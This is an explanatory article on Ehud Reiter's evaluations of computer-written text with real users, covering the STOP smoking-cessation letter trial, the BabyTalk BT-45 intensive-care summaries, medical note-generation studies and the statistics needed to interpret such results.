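# Ehud Reiter's evaluations with real users: the STOP letters, BabyTalk and the case for reporting failures

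## What does it mean to test computer-written text on real users?

Ehud Reiter is a computer scientist who has worked since the late 1980s on natural language generation (NLG), the production of text by computer. He did most of that work at the University of Aberdeen, much of it on health care. In two of his projects there, STOP and BabyTalk, researchers tested computer-written texts on the kind of readers they were meant for, and neither trial came out as the researchers had hoped. STOP's personalised letters did no better than a standard letter at getting smokers to quit, and readers made worse decisions with BabyTalk's summaries of intensive care data than with experts' summaries. Reiter has since argued that researchers should publish their failures and judge language technology by its measured effects in use.

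Reiter joined Aberdeen in 1995 and held a chair in computing science, according to the University of Aberdeen's staff page, *Professor Ehud Reiter*. In 2010 he co-founded Arria NLG, a university spin-out whose software writes financial reports and weather forecasts, and he was its chief scientist for many years. He wrote a standard textbook on natural language generation with Robert Dale in 2000 and another textbook alone in 2025. His widely read blog often discusses badly run experiments. He retired from the university in 2026, and colleagues marked this with RetroEval, a *Symposium on Natural Language Generation Evaluations* (2026), on 1 and 2 June. In *Retirement Plans* (2026), Reiter promised to keep writing about experimental rigour. He finds the low standard of rigour in his field very frustrating.

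### How a rule-based system writes

STOP and BabyTalk used rules written by people, rather than learned from examples, to choose what to say, put it in order and turn it into sentences. For example, one smoker indicated on a questionnaire that cigarettes helped her with stress and that she feared putting on weight, so her STOP letter has a paragraph on each worry. Her reasons for stopping come before these obstacles. The paragraph on weight opens with "You also said" because it follows another obstacle, and a single sentence names all the family, friends and workmates whose support she expected. When a smoker left a question blank, default rules supplied something general.

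Such a system can write only what its rules allow, and a developer who finds a bad sentence can look for the rule that produced it. Large language models learn from enormous collections of text to predict what comes next, rather than following hand-written rules. This makes them far more fluent and flexible, but it also makes their errors harder to trace.

### Four kinds of evaluation, one piece of software

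Developers can test any program that writes text under conditions more or less close to real use. One well-documented example is software from Babylon, a digital healthcare company whose doctors saw patients by video. The software transcribed each consultation, and a neural network trained on past consultations drafted a note for the patient's record, which the doctor then corrected. Reiter co-authored the two published studies described below.

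Metric evaluation is the furthest from real use. A program scores the system's output on a fixed test set, usually by comparing each draft with a reference text that a person wrote. ROUGE, the usual metric for summaries, counts shared words and word sequences. Levenshtein distance counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2022) compared 18 metrics with a measure doctors would care about, the time it takes to correct a draft note. It used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the notes in the same order and 0 when their orders show no tendency to agree.

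They compared the metrics with a crude baseline, the number of sentences in the note, which correlates with correction time at 0.413. With the consulting doctor's own note as the reference, only three metrics did better: Levenshtein distance (0.547), BertScore, which compares texts using a neural network (0.497), and METEOR, another overlap measure (0.415). Every variant of ROUGE did worse. The metrics did much better when the reference was the corrected draft, but that text doesn't exist until a doctor has made the corrections.

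In a rating study, people judge how good, accurate or useful a text is, often by saying how far they agree with a statement such as "This text is accurate". In an annotation study, they mark individual errors, a method Reiter (2024) recommends in lecture slides as more objective. The five general practitioners (GPs) in Moramarco's study found an average of 3.9 incorrect statements and 6.6 omissions per generated note. They also found errors in doctors' notes, with an average of 1.3 incorrect statements and 3.9 omissions.

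Doctors' opinions of working with the software were more favourable. Knoll, Moramarco and colleagues (2022), in *User-Driven Research of Medical Note Generation Software*, tested a version of it in live practice for three weeks, with five GPs and over 300 consultations. On a scale from 1 to 10, the doctors' average rating for how easily they could focus on the patient rose from 6.2 to 8.3, but their rating for finishing the note within the ten-minute appointment rose only from 4.8 to 5.5. All five wanted to keep the tool. These ratings are weak evidence of a benefit, because there were only five volunteers and no comparison group. Observing the doctors at work also showed that they all went back to typing their own notes in difficult consultations, such as those with several entangled complaints, which the ratings alone would not have revealed.

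Task-based evaluation, also called extrinsic evaluation, measures how well people perform a set task with a text, outside normal use. Moramarco and colleagues had GPs listen to 57 mock consultations and correct five notes for each. Four came from the software and one from the doctor who had held the consultation, but the GPs weren't told that any were written by a human. Correcting a generated note took 136.4 seconds on average, compared with 96.5 seconds for the doctor's note. The software did clearly worse, but this comparison seldom arises in a surgery, where the alternative to correcting a draft is writing the note oneself. A smaller study by some of the same researchers had found that correcting was faster than writing from scratch, though perhaps more mentally demanding.

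Impact evaluation measures what changes for real users once a system is deployed. The measure is a key performance indicator (KPI), an outcome that the users care about. Reiter (2025), in *We Should Evaluate Real-World Impact*, estimates that perhaps one paper in a thousand in the field's main archive contains such an evaluation. He takes his example from Francesco Moramarco's 2024 doctoral thesis. Moramarco calculated how long 20 clinicians spent writing notes before they had software to draft them, then how long they spent correcting the drafts over seven months of real consultations. They were 9% faster with the software. A check of 20 notes from each period found slightly fewer mistakes in the corrected drafts. Reiter calls the result positive but doubts that the saving would repay the cost of the tool.

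The software changed between these studies, so the figures are not a strict comparison of methods. Still, nobody could have worked out the 9% from a ROUGE score or from all five doctors wanting to keep the tool. The choice of KPI also matters, because the doctors who saw early designs expected the main gain to be more attention to the patient rather than time saved, and measuring time does not capture that.

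The four kinds of evaluation are ordered by how closely what they measure matches the benefit users want. The setting can vary separately. For example, Knoll and colleagues collected opinions in live practice. Reiter (2017) accordingly divided both rating and task-based studies into controlled and real-world ones in *Types of NLG Evaluation*. At that time he described task-based evaluation as measuring "real-world impact", a phrase he now uses only for deployed systems.

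Other software shows wider gaps. In slides for a talk on his impact paper, Reiter cites Joel Becker and colleagues' randomised trial of early-2025 AI coding tools. The tools had excellent benchmark scores, and the experienced developers who used them believed they helped, but the developers were more productive without them. In *NLG Evaluation*, Reiter (2026) describes Andrew Bean and colleagues' study of health advice from language models. The models did well when they received a medical scenario directly and when another model played the patient, but much worse with human users, who often explained themselves confusingly.

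This kind of gap can widen once people start working to raise the score. Goodhart's law is the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If Babylon's engineers had tried to raise the share of the doctor's words that reappear in the draft, longer drafts would tend to contain more of those words, so the score could rise while the doctor had more to read and delete. Reiter holds that impact evaluation escapes the problem because it measures the KPI directly. That is true only to the extent that the KPI covers what users want. Correction time would also fall if tired doctors stopped checking the drafts, and the separate count of mistakes guarded Moramarco's result against that explanation.

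### What the numbers need behind them

Reiter acknowledges a weakness in Moramarco's design, which is that the two sets of timings come from different periods. Over seven months, the mix of illnesses changes with the season and doctors get quicker at using a familiar screen. A control group addresses this problem. Its members go without the new treatment over the same period, and their outcomes show what would have happened anyway. If people chose their own group, the keenest might choose the new treatment and do better because they were keen. Random assignment places people in groups by chance, so the groups differ at the outset only by luck, and statistics can estimate how large an effect luck might have. An experiment with a control group and random assignment is called a randomised controlled trial.

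In an invented trial, 100 people receive a personalised letter and 100 a standard one. Fifteen people with the personalised letter reach their goal, against ten with the standard letter, a difference of five percentage points. The 95% confidence interval around that difference runs from about −4 to +14 points. If researchers repeated the trial many times and computed the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the two letters worked equally well. Here it is about 0.29, which does not mean that the letter has a 29% chance of being useless. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, so this one is not.

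This trial was too small to show whether personalising the letters makes a difference. The interval includes zero, but it also includes a gain of 14 points, which would be a large benefit. With 1,000 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval would shrink to between 2 and 8 points and p would fall below 0.001. This is why a negative result, an experiment that does not find the benefit it was set up to find, needs to be reported with its confidence interval. A narrow interval around zero rules out any large benefit, which a wide one cannot do.

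An improvement is much harder to detect when success is rare. A trial needs roughly 5,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 3% to 4%.

The opposite error, finding an effect that isn't there, becomes more likely when researchers test many outcomes. A researcher who tests 20 unrelated outcomes of a worthless treatment has nearly a two in three chance of finding at least one with p below 0.05. Reiter warned on his blog in 2017 that many of the field's results would be "garbage" unless it dealt better with multiple hypotheses. The same caution applies when a trial fails overall and researchers then search for a group of patients or readers in whom the treatment seems to have worked.

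### NLG evaluation around 2000

Few of these methods were in use when Reiter entered the field. In 1990, the year he received his doctorate, the international NLG conference had 25 papers, and by his count none tested a hypothesis with numbers. Researchers defended their systems on linguistic or engineering grounds, for instance by arguing that a system's grammar handled some difficult construction better. The 38 papers at the 2000 conference included rating studies, metric evaluations and a task-based evaluation, but the field still had no standard method.

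The task-based studies of the period were small. *Using a Randomised Controlled Clinical Trial to Evaluate an NLG System* (Reiter, Robertson and colleagues, 2001) lists three. John Levine and Chris Mellish (1995) had ten people try out IDAS, a system that generated technical documentation, and gave them no other text for comparison. Michael Young (1999) compared instructions from different NLG algorithms, using 26 people. Giuseppe Carenini and Johanna Moore (2000) came closest to testing computer-written text against an alternative. Some of their 30 subjects read computer-written arguments for a particular choice, while others had only the underlying data.

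Having few participants was not necessarily a fault. Young, for example, counted the mistakes people made in following instructions, and such counts give far more information per person than a rare yes-or-no outcome. The more serious problem was what the studies compared. A developer could show that one algorithm worked better than another without knowing whether either worked better than a photocopied leaflet. Two other groups had compared computer-written texts with human-written ones, but they asked experts for opinions and did not measure the texts' effects on readers. Reiter and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had rigorously compared the effects of NLG and non-NLG texts.

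The cheaper methods were hardly available for STOP. A metric compares the computer's text with a reference text, but nobody wrote personalised letters to smokers. A rating study had no obvious judges, because the many health professionals who were expert at talking to individual smokers had no experience of writing to them individually. Reiter and colleagues argued that in such a case a controlled experiment on the readers may be the only way to find out whether the letters work.

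## Did personalised letters help smokers to stop?

In *Knowledge Acquisition for Content Selection* (1997), Reiter and his colleagues wrote that computer-written letters to smokers by Strecher and colleagues had inspired STOP. They hoped to get better results through better language generation and better ways of collecting expert knowledge. The case for such letters was still weak. *Cost effectiveness of computer tailored and non-tailored smoking cessation letters* (Lennox, Osman and colleagues, 2001), the medical report of the STOP trial, pointed out that two North American studies had found benefits but had few participants and relied on smokers' own reports that they had stopped.

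### From questionnaire to letter

Each smoker filled in a four-page multiple-choice questionnaire on paper. Staff scanned it, STOP produced a letter from the answers, and the smoker received the letter by post as a sheet of A4 folded into four small pages. The two inside pages held most of the tailored text. STOP chose the back page from 16 versions.

STOP's rules first put each smoker into one of seven categories. They started from "stage of change", a psychological model that classifies people by how soon they intend to act. In this model, smokers are "pre-contemplators" if they do not intend to stop within six months, "contemplators" if they intend to stop within six months but not within one, and "preparers" if they intend to stop within a month.

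About 67% of smokers around Aberdeen were pre-contemplators, so the team wanted to divide that group further. *Knowledge Acquisition for Natural Language Generation* (Reiter, Robertson and Osman, 2000) describes how three doctors sorted completed questionnaires into piles and explained their choices aloud. The doctors did not fully agree, but they accepted a compromise based on how much each smoker wanted to stop. The team added the question "Would you like to stop smoking if it was easy?" and used the smoker's "decisional balance", which weighs what the smoker likes about smoking against what he or she dislikes.

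| Category | Stage of change | Wish to stop and decisional balance | Main emphasis of the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pre-contemplator | Would not like to stop even if it was easy | Short and unargumentative, with reasons to be confident |
| 2 | Pre-contemplator | Might like to stop; balance mixed or in favour of smoking | Motivation |
| 3 | Pre-contemplator | Might like to stop; dislikes outweigh likes | Confidence and coping with difficulties |
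| 4 | Contemplator | Balance mixed or in favour of smoking | Planning an attempt, with extra motivation |
| 5 | Contemplator | Dislikes outweigh likes | Planning an attempt |
| 6 | Preparer | Balance mixed or in favour of smoking | How to stop |
| 7 | Preparer | Dislikes outweigh likes | How to stop |

The woman who worried about stress and weight had smoked for 20 years and did not intend to stop in the next six months. She was not sure whether she would like to stop if it was easy, but her letter lists nine things she disliked about smoking and only six that she liked. This put her in category 3, so most of her letter is about confidence and obstacles.

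Within each category, the smoker's individual answers determined the text. *Acquiring Correct Knowledge for Natural Language Generation* (Reiter, Sripada and Robertson, 2003) describes where one rule came from. A doctor was writing a letter to a smoker while thinking aloud into a tape recorder. He noticed from the questionnaire that the man had once stopped for several weeks, and called this encouraging. He then wrote a long paragraph explaining that most people who succeed have failed once or twice before, and that the man was now more likely to stop for good than someone who had never managed to stop.

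After several such sessions the team settled on a rule. If the smoker had tried to stop before and the letter had a section on building confidence, that section would mention the attempt. It would say how long the attempt lasted if that was over a week, and otherwise how recent it was, provided it fell within the past six months. The woman's letter acknowledges that she doesn't feel confident and lists three things in her favour, beginning with "You have stopped before for more than a month." Little of the doctor's explanation remains. Reiter and colleagues say such simplification is common, often because the expert has much more knowledge than the program.

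### The trial

The team searched the records of six general practices in Aberdeen for smokers aged 17 to 65 and wrote to 7,427 patients. Of these, 2,553 returned the questionnaire and took part. A computer then randomly assigned each of them to receive the tailored letter, a non-tailored letter, or only a note of thanks.

The non-tailored letter was essentially what STOP produced from a blank questionnaire, with some tidying by hand. It listed common likes and dislikes about smoking, invited readers to add their own, and gave practical advice, such as delaying the first cigarette of the day by half an hour, picking a day to stop and getting rid of ashtrays the night before. This was a demanding comparison because both letters drew on the same experts and the same stock of text. If the tailored letter had done better, a glossier leaflet or better-informed advice could not have explained the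 difference.

Six months later, Lennox and colleagues asked everyone whether they had smoked "even a puff" in the last seven days. A nurse tried to collect saliva from the 154 people who said they had not, to test it for cotinine, a chemical trace of nicotine. Thirty-three had started smoking again before they could give a sample, and others refused or could not arrange a visit. The tests confirmed that 89 people had stopped. The researchers counted everyone else as a smoker, including those who never answered the follow-up.

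These strict rules lowered the overall success rate from the 6.0% that smokers claimed to a validated 3.5%. They also explain why STOP's rates look so low compared with the 19% and 25% in two earlier studies of computer-generated letters. Those studies relied on self-report and left out people who dropped out. Lennox and colleagues calculated that the same methods would have given STOP a rate of 20% or more.

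The trial took 20 months and cost about £75,000, or roughly £30 per participant. Most of the money paid for staff to send over 10,000 mailings and process the replies. In 2001, Reiter and colleagues believed it was the longest and most expensive evaluation of an NLG system so far.

| Group | Validated cessation | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored letter | 30 of 857 | 3.5% | 2.3% to 4.7% |
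| Non-tailored letter | 37 of 846 | 4.4% | 3.0% to 5.8% |
| No letter | 22 of 850 | 2.6% | 1.5% to 3.7% |

### What the result rules out

Reiter, Robertson and Osman wrote in *Lessons from a failure* (2003) that the trial showed STOP was not effective, since smokers were as likely to stop with the non-tailored letter as with the tailored one. This conclusion is a little too strong. The cessation rate was about 0.9 percentage points lower with the tailored letter than with the non-tailored one (95% confidence interval about −2.7 to +1.0 points), so tailoring is unlikely to have added much more than one point. But when only 4.4% of people stop with a standard letter, one more point would mean over a fifth more people stopping, which would be well worth having from a cheap letter.

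The comparison with no letter is just as uncertain. The quit rate was about 0.9 percentage points higher with the tailored letter, with an interval from about −0.7 to +2.5. The letter may have had no effect, or it may have helped about as much as brief advice from a doctor, which adds two or three points.

The researchers expected 8% of the control group to stop and wanted to be able to detect a rise to 13%, which required 590 people in each group. Only 2.6% of the control group stopped. With a rate that low, a trial with 850 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if the letter roughly doubles the number who stop.

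By chance, the tailored group had the highest proportion of heavy smokers and the non-tailored group the lowest, but this does not explain the result. Among lighter smokers, 25 of 563 stopped with the tailored letter and 31 of 597 with the non-tailored one.

### The case for the standard letter

Lennox and colleagues, writing for doctors, concluded from the same trial that a brief standard letter from the practice helps smokers to stop at very little cost. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they found that people who received the non-tailored letter were 66% more likely to have stopped than people who received no letter (P=0.07). They estimated a cost of £37 to £89 for each additional person who stopped. For the higher figure, they assumed that none of the patients who did not respond were smokers, so every letter to them would be wasted.

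The standard letter may well have worked, but the paper states this too firmly. The adjusted interval ranges from a 4% fall to a 186% rise in quitting, and if the true benefit is near the bottom of that range, each success would cost far more than £89. The evidence that the standard letter worked and the tailored one didn't is weaker still. The adjusted estimate for the tailored letter was a 39% increase (P=0.25), so neither letter reached the conventional threshold for statistical significance, and the direct comparison between them does not show that one was better.

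Smokers did pay more attention to the tailored letter. At follow-up, 64% remembered receiving it, compared with 46% for the non-tailored letter, and 29% had kept it, compared with 19%. Recall was unreliable, since about a fifth of the people who had received no such letter also said they remembered one. But people did not differ significantly in how useful or relevant they found the two letters. One recipient carried the tailored letter everywhere and looked at it when tempted to smoke, while another found it patronising.

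One result for tailoring was encouraging. Among heavy smokers who had not stopped, those with the tailored letter were 76% more likely than those with no letter to have moved closer to quitting, for example from having no intention of stopping to planning to stop within six months (P=0.02). Lennox and colleagues had planned to look at heavy smokers separately, but this finding came from an analysis they did after the main one, and they said it needed confirmation. Two letters, four overlapping subgroups and two outcomes allow up to 16 comparisons, so one p-value of 0.02 is not surprising. The finding also concerns a change of intention, which is only a step towards stopping.

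### Four possible explanations

Reiter and colleagues offered four explanations for STOP's failure and admitted that the trial could not tell them which was right.

One possible explanation is that tailoring can't make much difference, because what matters is hearing from one's doctor at all. In support, they noted that a short conversation with a doctor about smoking has a success rate of about 2%, close to the 1.8 percentage points by which the non-tailored letter beat no letter. But the 1.8-point estimate is too uncertain for this similarity to prove much. Both letters carried the practice's logo and appeared to come from the practice. Lennox and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which a letter signed by a physician worked better than an unsigned one.

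Another possibility is that tailoring needs far more information than a multiple-choice questionnaire can supply. In a small pilot study, many smokers responded to the letters with details of their own lives. A single mother had started smoking again after her child's tantrum, and an older woman had already tried several techniques without success. The doctors used this kind of detail when they could, and drew inferences that STOP had no means of making. One guessed from a patient's address that he lived several floors up, and reasoned that he might be unable to leave home if his breathing got worse.

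The trial did not test whether richer information about each smoker would help, since every tailored letter was based on the same questionnaire. A large language model could now gather such information in conversation. *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging* (Abroms, Wysota and colleagues, 2025) tried out a chatbot of this sort with 23 smokers to see whether it was feasible and acceptable. A study of that size cannot show whether the chatbot helps people to stop.

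The explanation with the most specific evidence is that STOP's rules were wrong. The team followed the stage-of-change model, so it gave no practical advice on stopping to smokers who did not intend to stop. As a result, only about a third of the tailored letters contained such advice, while every non-tailored letter did. Its absence was the most common complaint about the content of the tailored letters. Some of the experts had included practical advice when they themselves wrote to smokers who did not intend to stop. Reiter and colleagues later decided that leaving it out was probably a mistake.

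The results for different kinds of smoker do not fit this account well. If the missing advice was the problem, the non-tailored letter should have had its clearest advantage among pre-contemplators, who received the advice only in that letter. Lennox and colleagues found no difference between either letter and no letter in this group. The non-tailored letter looked most promising among people who already intended to stop (P=0.08), but STOP's rules also provided for practical advice in the tailored letters to these people. Few pre-contemplators stopped, so the comparison is weak, but it does not support the idea that adding the advice would have made the tailored letter effective.

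The rules had other faults. The team had based them largely on 30 think-aloud sessions, covering just 24 questionnaires, with five health professionals who were new to writing such letters. When one doctor repeated the exercise 15 months later, five of seven smokers preferred his new letter to his old one, so he had apparently still been learning to write them during the original sessions. After analysing the questionnaires from the trial, Reiter and colleagues also concluded that it might have been useful to classify smokers by how addicted they were. The doctors had suggested something similar during the sorting exercise, but the team had not acted on it. By the time the trial data arrived, it was too late to change the system.

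These faults limit what the trial can show about tailoring in general. It tested only one set of rules, and for many smokers those rules removed advice as well as adding personal detail.

The remaining explanation is that the letters helped some people but the trial was too small to show it. Among discouraged smokers, who wanted to stop but did not intend to try, the cessation rate was 60% higher with the tailored letter than with the non-tailored one, but the numbers were far too small for this to be statistically significant. Sample size cannot fully explain the result, though, because the tailored letter did slightly worse than the non-tailored one overall. A larger trial would have helped only if that difference was due to chance.

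### Later evidence on tailored advice

The closest British successor to STOP, *ESCAPE*, was much larger. Gilbert, Leurent and colleagues (2013) recruited smokers through 123 general practices and analysed results for 6,697 of them. One group received a standard package of information, and the other received the same package plus two tailored reports. After six months, 3.2% of the tailored group said that they had not smoked for at least three months, compared with 2.7% of the standard group, a difference that chance could easily explain (P=0.15). More people in the tailored group had tried to stop (32.3% against 29.6%).

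Even this small difference may overstate the benefit of tailoring, since the tailored group received additional material and nobody checked the smokers' claims to have stopped. Wu, Parrott and colleagues (2013), in *Cost-effectiveness of computer-tailored smoking cessation advice in primary care*, put the extra cost of the reports at about £9 per person and estimated a 54% to 58% chance that this was good value by the usual British standards.

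Cochrane, which pools the results of medical trials, has reviewed printed advice for smokers in *Print-based self-help interventions for smoking cessation*. In an earlier version, the reviewers concluded that tailored materials worked better than non-tailored ones. The 2019 version, summarised in Cochrane's *Do printed self-help materials help people to quit smoking?*, separates the effect of tailoring from that of contacting people more often. It uses risk ratios, where 1.34 means that 134 people stop for every 100 who would have stopped otherwise.

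| Comparison | Trials | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored materials against no materials | 10 | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Tailored against non-tailored, with more mailings for the tailored group | 9 | 1.42 | 1.20 to 1.68 |
| Tailored against non-tailored, with equal contact | 10 | 1.07 | 0.89 to 1.30 |

Tailored materials help people to stop smoking, but much of their apparent advantage over standard materials seems to come from the extra mailings. When both groups receive the same amount of contact, the best estimate is a 7% improvement, and the confidence interval includes both a slight harm and a useful gain.

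STOP's results look less like a failure against this background. Its raw figures give a risk ratio of about 1.35 for the tailored letter against no letter, which is almost exactly Cochrane's pooled estimate, though the interval runs from about 0.8 to 2.3. The ratio for the tailored letter against the non-tailored one is about 0.80, and Cochrane's 1.07 is well within its interval of 0.5 to 1.3. STOP meets the entry criteria for the Cochrane review, so the two sets of figures may not be independent. Still, STOP's letter most likely had a small benefit that the trial could not detect, with little or none of it due to the tailoring.

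Wider reviews suggest that tailoring may have some effect. Cochrane's *Does behavioural support help people to stop smoking?* (2021) analysed 312 trials of counselling, text messages, printed advice and other support. It found that individual tailoring probably helps slightly, but the evidence did not rule out that it makes no meaningful difference. *Efficacy of digital Interventions for smoking cessation by technology type* (2026), an analysis of 152 trials, reports a risk ratio of 1.86 for personalised digital programmes compared with standard care. That comparison does not separate the effect of personalising a programme from the effect of having one at all, and the analysis rates its evidence as low to moderate in strength.

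A personalised letter may be more useful for getting smokers to come in for stronger help. NIHR's *Personalised letters and a taster session help double attendance* describes an English trial, Start2quit, in which researchers sent smokers a letter about their own risk of serious illness and an invitation to a taster session at a local stop-smoking service. Attendance at the service doubled. The control group received a generic letter and no taster session, so the trial cannot show how much of the increase was due to the personalised letter.

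## Did computer-written summaries help intensive care staff decide?

The STOP team had to wait six months to find out which smokers had quit, and few had. BabyTalk's readers were doctors and nurses choosing treatments for sick newborns, so researchers could score their decisions immediately.

Sensors attached to a baby in intensive care record heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and blood gases as often as once a second. Staff usually see the readings as line graphs on a screen beside the cot. The graphs contain many artefacts, false readings that appear when a sensor slips, falls off or is moved. Junior staff in particular may struggle to tell an artefact from a real change in the baby's condition.

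In *A comparison of graphical and textual presentations of time series data*, Law, Freer and colleagues (2005) tested whether staff made better decisions with written descriptions than with graphs. Two experts wrote summaries of about 40 minutes of readings, describing the baby's state without interpreting it. Forty doctors and nurses then looked at past cases, half as graphs and half as text, and picked suitable actions from a list of 18. They chose more of the appropriate actions when they had the text, and they were no slower. Most still said they preferred the graphs, so judging the formats by opinion alone would have favoured the one that led to worse decisions.

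Some of these summaries took people several hours to write, so no hospital could use them routinely. BabyTalk, a project of the universities of Aberdeen and Edinburgh, set out to produce them by computer.

### From sensor readings to sentences

The first BabyTalk system, BT-45, summarised about 45 minutes of sensor readings and logged events, such as drugs given and equipment adjusted. *The Importance of Narrative and Other Lessons from an Evaluation* (2008), by Reiter, Gatt and colleagues, describes the system's four stages. In one of the paper's examples, staff observed a baby from 13:30 to 14:10. They tried three times in that period to put a line, a thin tube, into one of the baby's veins, and had to take it out each time.

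1. **Signal analysis.** The software searched the sensor readings for patterns such as spikes and sudden drops, and for probable artefacts.
2. **Data abstraction.** Rules combined single events into larger ones. The log had six entries for the line, three insertions and three removals between 13:53 and 14:09, and BT-45 merged them into one failed procedure.
3. **Document planning.** More rules chose what to mention and how to arrange it, mainly according to medical importance and the causal links between events. The failed procedure went into the summary, while most of the spikes in oxygen and carbon dioxide did not.
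4. **Wording.** The software turned the chosen events into English: "There were 3 failed attempts to insert a peripheral venous line at 13:53."

### Graphs, experts' texts and BT-45's texts

van der Meulen, Logie and colleagues (2008), in *When a Graph is Poorer Than 100 Words*, tested BT-45 on 35 doctors and nurses from the neonatal unit of the Royal Infirmary of Edinburgh, including all its junior and senior doctors. They prepared 24 past cases in three versions: graphs, a text by human experts and a text by BT-45. Each person saw eight cases in each format and no case twice. The researchers rotated the formats between people, so that one format would not get all the easy cases. They did not tell anyone that a computer had written some of the texts. Staff had three minutes for each case, which was nearly always enough, since they ran out of time in only 10 of 840 attempts.

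The experts' texts set a high standard because a consultant and two experienced nurses each wrote a summary of every case, then agreed on a joint version. They also decided in advance which of the 18 possible actions were appropriate in each case, which were inappropriate because they could do harm, and which were neutral.

A person's score for a case was the share of the appropriate actions they chose minus the share of the inappropriate ones. The failed-line case had four appropriate actions, two neutral ones and 12 inappropriate ones. Someone who chose two appropriate actions and one inappropriate one would score 2/4 − 1/12, or about 0.42. The highest possible score was 1, and someone who ticked every box scored 0.

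| Staff group | People | Graphs | Experts' text | BT-45 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior nurses | 8 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Senior nurses | 9 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Junior doctors | 9 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Senior doctors | 9 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Everyone | 35 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

In a case with four appropriate actions, each one is worth 0.25, so the gap of 0.05 between the two kinds of text is like finding one more appropriate action in every five such cases.

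The statistical evidence for this gap is moderate. A test of all three formats together narrowly missed the conventional threshold for significance (p=0.06). When van der Meulen and colleagues compared the formats in pairs, the experts' texts did better than both the graphs and BT-45's texts, each with p below 0.05. The advantage over graphs is more convincing because Law and colleagues had already found it. The published test implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.09 for the advantage over BT-45, so the true gap could be trivial or nearly twice the estimate.

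A further analysis compared the formats case by case instead of person by person, and the experts' texts again did better than both alternatives (p<0.005). But the published details of that test imply more data points than 24 cases in three formats can supply, so the test may overstate the evidence.

Much of the gap came from the eight junior nurses, who scored 0.15 higher with the experts' texts than with BT-45's. Among the other 27 people, the average gap was about 0.02. If this difference is real, it matters, because inexperienced staff are the people such a system should help most. But it could be chance. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so the researchers did not analyse them further.

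On average, staff did about as well with BT-45's summaries as with the graphs, and Reiter and colleagues describe the two as equally effective. But a study of 35 people could easily miss a modest difference in either direction. The comparison may also have favoured the graphs, because the staff used similar graphs every day and had no practice with computer-written summaries.

A fairly good score can include a dangerous choice because, in the case of the failed line, an appropriate action adds 0.25 to the score and a potentially harmful one takes away only 0.08. The researchers also tried two other measures. With the experts' texts, staff found a larger share of the appropriate actions, but the share of their choices that were appropriate did not differ significantly between formats. The experiment therefore did not show that the experts' texts made any given choice more likely to be right.

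### Where BT-45's texts fell short

The researchers had picked three cases leading up to each of seven main actions, and three more in which the right decision was to do nothing. Reiter and colleagues broke the scores down by these categories.

| Main action | Experts' text | BT-45 text |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust monitoring equipment | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| Manage temperature | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| No action | 0.61 | 0.43 |
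| Extubate (take out the breathing tube) | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Adjust CPAP (air supplied under pressure) | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Adjust ventilation | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Suction (clear the airway) | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Support blood pressure | 0.45 | 0.55 |

BT-45 did clearly worse in three kinds of case and about as well or better in the other five. There were only three cases of each kind, so one badly written summary could shift a figure a good deal. The test that Reiter and colleagues report (p<0.001) shows that scores depended on the kind of case, but it doesn't show whether the gap between the texts did too. Still, the three large gaps are easier to believe because each has a possible explanation in the texts.

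The largest gap was in cases where staff needed to check the monitoring equipment. BT-45's rules gave little importance to artefacts, which makes sense when the baby needs treatment and faulty readings would only distract. But when the sensor is the problem, staff need to know about the artefacts. In the case of the failed line, blood oxygen appeared to reach 19 kilopascals, an implausibly high value. BT-45 correctly classified this as an artefact and left it out. The experts reported the high reading and added, "There are several episodes of artefact in the oxygen saturation trace."

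This fault is hard to fix because deciding whether an artefact is worth mentioning requires working out whether the baby or the equipment needs attention, and BT-45 was not built to make diagnoses.

In the temperature cases, BT-45 had the right facts but scattered them. Nurses need to compare the temperature at the centre of the body with that at the toes, because a difference can be a sign of trouble. In one summary, BT-45 listed both starting values among other readings, then reported in the next paragraph that the toe temperature, T2, had fallen to 33.4. The experts wrote, "He is warm centrally but T2 drifts down over the 45 minutes". Across all 24 cases, BT-45 wrote 18 paragraphs that mentioned only one of the two temperatures, while the experts wrote three.

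The same extract helps explain the cases that called for no action. To decide to leave a baby alone, staff need an overall picture of how the baby has been. BT-45 detected events lasting seconds better than trends lasting many minutes, and it gave a starting value and a later value where the experts described the whole period.

These examples also suggest that the comparison may have favoured the experts' texts. The experts were supposed to describe the data without interpreting it, and a computer scientist checked their texts for clinical interpretation. But "warm centrally" is a judgement about a reading of 36.4 degrees, and calling a reading an artefact comes close to telling staff to check the sensor. The researchers accept that some interpretation was inevitable. The experts had also decided which actions were appropriate, so they may have emphasised the facts that pointed to those actions,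 perhaps unintentionally. BT-45 didn't have this knowledge, which may explain part of its disadvantage.

Staff also complained that one passage in BT-45's summary of the failed line made no sense. It reported that blood oxygen "suddenly decreased to 8.1" and soon afterwards that it "suddenly decreased to 9.3". The reading had shot up to 19 between the two falls, but BT-45 had omitted the rise because it was an artefact. It was reasonable to report the falls and to leave out the artefact, but doing both produced an impossible sequence. The experts made a similar slip in the same case, with a temperature that "fell" to a higher value than before, but nobody complained about it.

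BT-45 could also mislead readers about time. When it merged several events, it gave only the start time, so the three failed attempts all appeared to happen at 13:53. If the last attempt, at 14:08, had worked, the summary would have read, "After three attempts, at 13.53 a peripheral venous line was inserted successfully." Readers would think the line went in 15 minutes earlier than it did.

Two discourse analysts, Andy McKinlay and Chris McVittie, compared some of the summaries and judged that the experts' summaries had a much better narrative structure. BT-45 did not link related events into a coherent whole or end with a conclusion. The main lesson Reiter and colleagues drew was that software that summarises data needs to tell a story about it, and that NLG researchers had hardly studied how to do that for real events.

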